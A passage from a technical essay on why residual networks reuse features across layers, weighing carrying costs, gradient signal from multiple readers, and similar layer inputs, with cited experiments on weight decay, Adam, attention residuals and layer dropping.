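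Some of the fall in complexity could also come from the readout. Fel and colleagues assume each layer makes a feature as linearly readable as it can, but they note that this is not true early in training. A feature could be present at an early layer from the start of training and only later take a form that a linear readout can detect.

### More possible readers

More layers can read a feature that becomes available earlier, but they don't necessarily do so. If the French feature in a 50-layer network first becomes available at layer 30, only 20 later layers can read it. If training moves it to layer 5, 45 later layers can, though layer 45 might still be the only one that does.

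Two studies show that a network does not always use the information that is easiest to read from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers trained to count objects. In the middle layers, the positions that contained objects influenced the answer even though the count was hard to read from them. In the final layers, the count was easy to read from the same positions, but they no longer influenced the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the SAE features that a linear probe relies on with those that most affect a language model's choice between "true" and "false". The two sets overlapped little. Changing the features that only the probe relied on altered the probe's output but not the model's behaviour.

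Moving a feature earlier also means that the network has to carry it through more layers. If only layer 45 uses the feature, producing it at layer 5 instead of layer 30 adds 25 layers that carry it without using it. If training only minimised the downside of carrying features, it would produce each one just before the layer that uses it. Movement towards earlier layers therefore suggests either that carrying a feature has little downside in networks with skip connections, or that the feature is useful enough in the layers in between to outweigh the downside. Experimenters could distinguish these explanations by running the one-layer removal test on the layers in between, before and after the feature moves.

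## Could training produce reuse without a cost of carrying?

Features that many layers read could come to dominate a network simply because the network learns them faster. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much the change would reduce the loss. If layers 6 to 21 all read the French feature, sixteen layers contribute to the training signal for the weights that write it, compared with one layer for a feature that has a single reader.

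Skip connections also give neighbouring layers nearly the same inputs and gradients, so these layers may learn to read the same features. Neither explanation depends on a cost of carrying.

### How readers add to a writer's training signal

In a network with skip connections, the chain rule shows exactly how the readers' signals combine. Let g(l) be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations that enter layer l, and J(l) the Jacobian of f, the part that layer l adds. Since x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l)), a change in x(l) affects x(l+1) both directly and through f:

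g(l) = g(l+1) + J(l)ᵀ·g(l+1)

The training signal for the French feature is the dot product of this gradient with the feature's direction v. Applying the rule repeatedly, up to the final activations x(L), gives

v·g(l) = v·g(L) + [J(l)v]·g(l+1) + [J(l+1)v]·g(l+2) + … + [J(L−1)v]·g(L)

Here J(k)v is how much layer k's output changes when the French feature becomes slightly stronger, and v·g(L) is the feature's direct effect on the output. If a layer doesn't read the feature, J(k)v is zero and the layer neither adds to the signal nor reduces it. A layer that reads the feature 40 layers later therefore adds as much to the signal as one that reads it in the next layer, if both affect the loss equally.

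Suppose sixteen readers each contribute a term of size 1. If the terms all have the same sign, the total is 16 in magnitude. If their signs are unrelated, the variances add up to 16, so the total is typically about 4 in magnitude. If twelve readers push the feature up and four push it down, the total is 8.

The sum measures the feature's effect on the loss, not the number of its readers, so one reader that contributes 16 gives the same signal as sixteen that contribute 1 each. In a network that averages over many similar layers, each of sixteen readers may have only a sixteenth of the effect that a single reader would have, in which case having more readers brings no advantage.

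In a plain network, the signal also has to travel back through every layer between the one that reads a feature and the one that writes it. If each layer passes on 90% of the signal, only 1.6% of it gets from layer 45 to layer 5 (0.9³⁹ ≈ 0.016). Distance can therefore make a feature harder to learn in a plain network, even without weight decay.

### Faster learning and shared features

A small model shows how much difference the extra signal can make. Let a be the strength with which a layer writes a feature, and b the strength with which each of R readers uses it. Let s be the benefit to each reader. While a and b are small, gradient descent changes them at the rates

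a′ = R·s·b and b′ = s·a

Both then grow exponentially at the rate s·√R, so a feature with sixteen readers has four times the growth rate of a feature with one. By the time the first feature has grown a hundredfold, the second has grown only about threefold (100^(1/4) ≈ 3.2).

This head start only delays learning the feature that a single layer uses. With enough training the network would learn both features, unless the one used by many layers had already removed the error that the other would have corrected.

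Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, showed that such a head start can determine which solution a network reaches. Their networks are linear except for gates that switch parts of the network on or off for each input. The network must be able to turn any of M kinds of input into any of M kinds of output. It can use separate hidden weights for each of the M² combinations or share one set across all of them.

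In the paper's equations, hidden weights shared by P combinations learn at a rate proportional to P/M². With M = 10, this factor is 1 for weights shared by all 100 combinations and 0.01 for weights used by only one. The shared weights therefore remove most of the error before the separate ones have grown much. The loss is the squared error, with no penalty on weights.

When Saxe and colleagues trained a network on only some of the combinations, it reliably learned the shared solution once the training set included about 40% of them. The network then also handled combinations left out of training. The researchers found a similar threshold with altered images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. These results required small initial weights. Networks with large initial weights fitted the training data equally well but formed separate representations and failed on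 new combinations.

This is good evidence that gradient descent can favour shared features without a weight penalty. But in these experiments the features are shared across tasks rather than across layers at different depths, and the researchers chose the gates themselves.

#### What weight decay adds

Weight decay can turn the delay into exclusion. If it shrinks both a and b at the rate α, the growth rate in the small model becomes

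s·√R − α

Suppose s is half of α. A feature with sixteen readers then grows at the rate α, while a feature with one reader shrinks at half that rate and never develops. These rates don't depend on the distance between writer and reader.

Both explanations therefore predict that stronger weight decay will remove features with few readers. Telling them apart requires comparing features with the same number of readers and the same effect on the loss but different spans. If carrying a feature has a cost, those with long spans should disappear first, whereas the training signal alone gives no reason for span to matter in a network with skip connections.

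#### Why Adam weakens the effect

Most language models train with Adam or a similar optimiser, which makes the size of the gradient matter much less. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average u of the gradient's square, and moves the weight by an amount proportional to

m/√u

If every gradient becomes sixteen times larger, m and √u both become sixteen times larger, and the step stays the same.

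More readers can still help by making the signal more consistent. Suppose that the gradient from one reader averages 0.1 and varies between batches of training examples with a standard deviation of 1. The average step is then proportional to

0.1/√(0.1² + 1²) ≈ 0.10

With sixteen readers whose variations are independent, the mean rises to 1.6 and the standard deviation to 4:

1.6/√(1.6² + 4²) ≈ 0.37

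The sixteen readers speed up learning by a factor of about 3.7, not 16. If their gradients all vary together, for example because the same unusual sentences affect them all, the readers don't speed up learning at all.

Adam rescales updates per weight, though, not per feature. One weight usually helps to write several features, and the features with the largest gradients still have the most influence on its update.

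### Where a feature's training signal comes from

Few experiments trace a feature back to the signals that produced it. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) did this for features used at different positions in a text. They asked why transformers compute features that don't help to predict the next token.

If the next token is certain to be a comma, knowing that the text is French doesn't improve the prediction. A model may compute the French feature there anyway because attention steps at later positions read it. It may also do so because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so weights that detect French where it is useful also detect it where it isn't. Rofin and colleagues split the gradient into one part for each of these causes and a third from the immediate prediction.

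In one experiment, researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences whose first half was random and whose second half consisted of the tokens that had most often followed the token "A" in the first half. To solve the task, a model has to mark each token that comes after an "A", although the mark doesn't help predict the random token that follows. When the researchers blocked the training signal from later positions, the models failed to learn the task. This is direct evidence that a writer can need the training signal from distant readers in order to develop.

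The researchers also trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. These squares received less training signal than the others, and the model represented them less accurately. Their total influence, as the researchers measured it, had a 95% interval of 4.4 to 10.1, compared with 12.1 to 19.1 for the relevant squares. The immediate prediction clearly contributed to this total only for the relevant squares.

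A feature with more sources of training signal was thus better represented, as the gradient argument predicts. But these sources were positions in a text, not layers. Experimenters could use the same method to test layers by blocking the gradient from one reading layer at a time during training and checking whether the feature still develops. To account for the Adam optimizer, Rofin and colleagues kept a separate running average for each part of the gradient, so that the parts add up to the actual step.

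### Do neighbouring layers learn to read the same features?

Layers in an untrained residual network usually add little to the activations they receive. Suppose each layer adds a perpendicular vector a tenth as long as the original activations. The inputs to neighbouring layers then have a cosine similarity of about 0.995, and inputs ten layers apart about 0.95. The gradients at neighbouring layers are similar too, because g(l) is close to g(l+1) when J(l) is small.

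The gradient on the weights a layer uses to read its input is computed from that input and the gradient at the layer's output. If both are nearly the same in two neighbouring layers, gradient descent changes their weights in nearly the same way. Both layers then learn to read the same directions, even if one layer would have been enough.

Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this in 16-layer networks trained on MNIST. For each layer's weight matrix, they found the input direction that the matrix amplifies most. They averaged the absolute cosine similarity of these directions over all pairs of neighbouring layers. Random directions would score about 0.05. The table also shows the score for the gradients summed over training. GELU is an activation function similar to ReLU but smoother.

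| Network | Added-up gradients | Trained weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip connections, ReLU | 0.96 | 0.96 | 97.6% |
| Skip connections, no nonlinear step | 0.85 | 0.26 | 90.9% |
| No skip connections, ReLU | 0.11 | 0.36 | 72.7% |
| No skip connections, GELU | 0.16 | 0.23 | 93.9% |

In the network with skip connections and ReLU, the gradients scored 0.95 for similarity before training, while the weights scored 0.04. The similarity therefore began in the gradients and moved into the weights during training. Poor accuracy doesn't explain the low scores without skip connections, since the GELU network classified most digits correctly.

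Skip connections weren't enough to keep the layers similar. If a network has no nonlinear step, one can rotate the coordinates between its layers and adjust the weights without changing its output. The loss therefore doesn't keep the layers' directions together, and Adam gradually moves them apart. In one such network with very small initial weights, the similarity reached 0.99 after the first pass through the data and fell to about 0.19 by the fifteenth. When Jeong and colleagues removed the part of each Adam update that didn't affect the output, the similarity stayed above 0.8 over the period when it had previously collapsed. A nonlinear step such as the ReLU ties each layer to the same coordinates.

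The reported training settings list no weight decay, so this kind of shared reading probably doesn't depend on a weight penalty. The shared part is also only a small part of what each layer reads. The ReLU network's score fell from 0.96 to 0.25 when the comparison included all directions, weighted by squared strength.

#### Shared reading in Llama

The pattern also appears in Llama 3.1 8B, where random directions would score about 0.01. The matrices that determine which positions attention draws from scored 0.82 and 0.77, and one of the two that take the MLP's input from the stream scored 0.80. The matrix that selects the information attention moves scored only 0.13. Neighbouring layers may therefore use similar cues to select positions but move different information.

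A similarity of 0.82 between neighbouring layers doesn't imply that distant layers are similar. If the change in strongest direction from each layer to the next were independent of earlier changes, the similarity would fall to 0.37 after five layers (0.82⁵) and to 0.14 after ten. The strongest direction may also correspond to a nearly constant part of the stream rather than a useful feature. These weights are good evidence that neighbouring layers read from the stream in similar ways, but much weaker evidence that distant layers use the same feature.

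#### Alignment across whole networks

In *Residual Alignment*, Li and Papyan (2024) found similarity between more distant blocks in image classifiers. They calculated the Jacobian of each residual block, leaving out the skip connection, and compared the directions to which the blocks responded most strongly. These directions were unrelated before training. Training aligned them across blocks at different depths, along with the directions in which the blocks wrote. When they removed the skip connections from an eight-block network, training no longer produced this alignment.

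In fully connected networks, the blocks responded to no more directions than there were classes. Each image's activations also moved through the network in roughly equal steps along a line. The blocks all seem to do the same job of pushing the image further towards its class. They all read the same few directions but don't use them in many different ways.

Li and Papyan used unusually strong weight decay, which they report made the alignment stronger. A weight penalty could produce alignment by itself. Suppose 16 blocks together must make one direction four times as strong. If one block does all of this, it must add three times its input, and the square of that strength is 9. If all 16 blocks share the work equally, each adds about 9% and the squares sum to only 0.13. For two classes, Li and Papyan proved that a simplified network with such a penalty has a best solution in which every block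 acts on the same direction.

This penalty doesn't grow with the distance between a writer and a reader, so the alignment is no evidence for a carrying cost.

### Are the strongest features the most used?

Features can also differ greatly in strength even when the network uses them equally. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to compute several independent features, each through its own output. They measured how much of the variation in a layer's activations each feature explained.

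One network had to output an easy feature, the value of a single input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. It learned both perfectly, but the easy feature explained far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Features present in half of the training examples were also represented more strongly than equally difficult ones present in a tenth. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features in effect receive more gradient updates, so the network learns them earlier.

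In one set of image experiments, skip connections changed which feature networks represented most strongly. The networks had to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. Convolutional networks without skip connections represented colour most strongly. Colour is the easiest of the three because a single pixel can reveal it. Residual networks, which have skip connections, represented shape most strongly, although they too learned colour fastest. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that skip connections may favour features that combine information from a larger area.

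The result doesn't generalise well. Adding skip connections to simpler networks with binary inputs didn't change the balance between easy and hard features. When the images contained three objects, both kinds of convolutional network represented colour and texture more strongly than shape.

The networks without skip connections had to carry colour through many layers to a single output, yet colour was their strongest feature. Having to carry a feature that far therefore doesn't necessarily weaken it. But the task required the networks to keep colour, so the experiment can't show whether they would otherwise have dropped it.

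SAEs may recover easy features more reliably than hard ones, as they do common features, which would make easy features seem to last longer.

### What would direct links to earlier layers change?

Some architectures let a layer read the output of a much earlier layer directly. If features stay in the residual stream because a distant layer uses them, such links should make them persist through fewer layers, since the distant layer can read them directly. Features used by only a few distant layers should also become more common.

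Huang and colleagues found that layers in DenseNet spread their input weights over many earlier outputs, including those of the first layers in the block. Layers far apart therefore share information, though not necessarily the same features.

Hyper-connections keep several parallel copies of the residual stream. If the copies are x₁, x₂, …, each layer reads a learned mixture and then updates every copy:

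input = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …

new x_i = M_i1·x₁ + M_i2·x₂ + … + β_i·f(input)

The numbers α, M and β control how the layer reads, mixes and writes the copies. The network could keep the French feature in one copy, and layers that don't use it could read mostly from the others, so the feature would add little noise to their input.

#### Attention over earlier layers

A more recent design, called attention residuals, lets each layer choose among earlier outputs. As *Depth Memory* (2026) defines it, the input to layer l is

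a(l) = α(l,0)·v(0) + α(l,1)·v(1) + … + α(l,l−1)·v(l−1)

Here v(0) is the token's embedding, and v(i) is the output of layer i. The weights α are positive and add up to 1. Each layer computes them by comparing its query, a learned list of numbers, with a rescaled copy of every earlier output. An ordinary residual stream instead sums all the outputs with equal weight, as *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) points out.

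*Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a version in which every query starts at zero, which makes the weights equal. Each layer's input is then the average of all earlier outputs. Normalisation removes the difference between an average and a sum, so at first the layer gets much the same input as it would in an ordinary transformer. Any extra weight on particular layers has to come from training.

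A layer can greatly reduce interference by choosing which earlier layers' outputs to read. Suppose 20 earlier layers have each written five active features of strength 1 in random directions, in a stream of 4,096 dimensions. In an ordinary stream, a layer that reads one of these features gets noise from the other 99, with a standard deviation of 0.16. If it reads only the output that contains the feature, the other 19 outputs add no noise, and the four other features in that output produce noise with a standard deviation of 0.03.

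The main drawback is the memory needed to store every earlier output. To save memory, one version groups the layers into blocks and stores one sum for each completed block. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that uses blocks of eight layers, counting attention and MLP steps separately, so each block covers four ordinary transformer layers. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes another variant, which computes several independent sets of weights over the earlier outputs so that a layer can use more than one mixture of them.

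The block version allows a comparison within a single model. Once a layer has written the French feature, the feature stays in the running sum until the block ends. After that, a layer receives the feature only if it gives weight to that block's stored sum. If idle layers in later blocks give that sum little weight while a distant layer that uses the feature gives it a lot, the network has learned not to carry the feature through layers that don't use it.

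Nobody seems to have measured how long individual features last in such a model compared with an ordinary transformer. The reading weights would be a good place to start, but each weight applies to everything a layer or block has written, so experimenters would still need the one-layer removal test.

Direct links also alter the training signal. Ignoring normalisation, a layer that reads an output with a weight of 0.01 sends back only 1% of the signal it would send with a weight of 1. If adding direct links changes reuse, the cause could therefore be easier carrying or different gradients. To separate these causes, experimenters could compare features that receive similar training signals but have different spans.

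#### Dropping layers at random

Random layer dropping, also known as stochastic depth or droppath, skips some residual blocks at each training step and lets their inputs pass through unchanged. If each block is skipped on 30% of steps, a feature that only one block reads is useless on those steps, while a feature that sixteen blocks read almost always has at least one of them active. Dropping layers therefore favours features that several blocks read, even though it doesn't make features harder to carry.

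Li and Papyan found that a 30% chance of dropping made blocks align more closely, which fits this reasoning. However, they compared only two models and measured shared directions rather than the number of layers that need a feature.

A network may also rebuild a feature that a skip connection could have carried. Park (2024), in *Residual Droppath*, trained a 32-layer residual network to separate two spirals and plotted how each unit responded across the input space. Similar patterns appeared in layers far apart, while some layers between them had different ones. Park concluded that the network had rebuilt the patterns instead of passing them on unchanged. But the plots show only single units, so the information could have remained in the residual stream in another direction.

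Park then alternated ordinary layer dropping with steps that trained only the dropped blocks, to encourage networks to pass features on unchanged. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet50 trained this way reached 89.2% accuracy, compared with 88.1% under standard training. On ImageNet, ordinary layer dropping did slightly better, with 76.1% against 75.8% in a single run each. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether reuse increased.

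### What the explanations predict

The table compares what should happen if carrying features has a cost, if the layers that read a feature add to its training signal, and if neighbouring layers learn alike because they start with similar inputs and gradients. "Tested" means that an experiment has changed the relevant factor and measured the predicted outcome. Jacot and Kaiser's experiments with leaky skip connections don't qualify, because they measured the number of dimensions in use, not how many layers read a feature. Lampinen and colleagues found that width had little effect on the gap between easy and hard features, but they didn't measure how many layers read a feature either.

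| Change | Carrying cost | More training signal | Similar starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Stronger decay removes features with few readers, starting with those that have the longest spans. Untested | Shared features win even without decay. Tested for shared tasks, not layers. Stronger decay removes features with few readers at any span. Untested | Neighbouring layers read alike even without decay. Tested in small networks |
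| Wider stream | Features with few, distant readers become more common if room is scarce. Untested | Features with many readers keep their advantage. Untested | Neighbouring layers read alike at any width. Untested |
| Stronger skip connections | Features with few, distant readers become more common. Untested | Distant readers have more influence on which features develop. Untested | Neighbouring layers read more alike. Tested only by removing skip connections completely |
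| Direct links to earlier outputs | Features spend less time in the stream, and more of them have few, distant readers. Untested | Features with a large total signal still develop first. Untested | Neighbouring layers start alike but may diverge as they learn to read different outputs. Untested |
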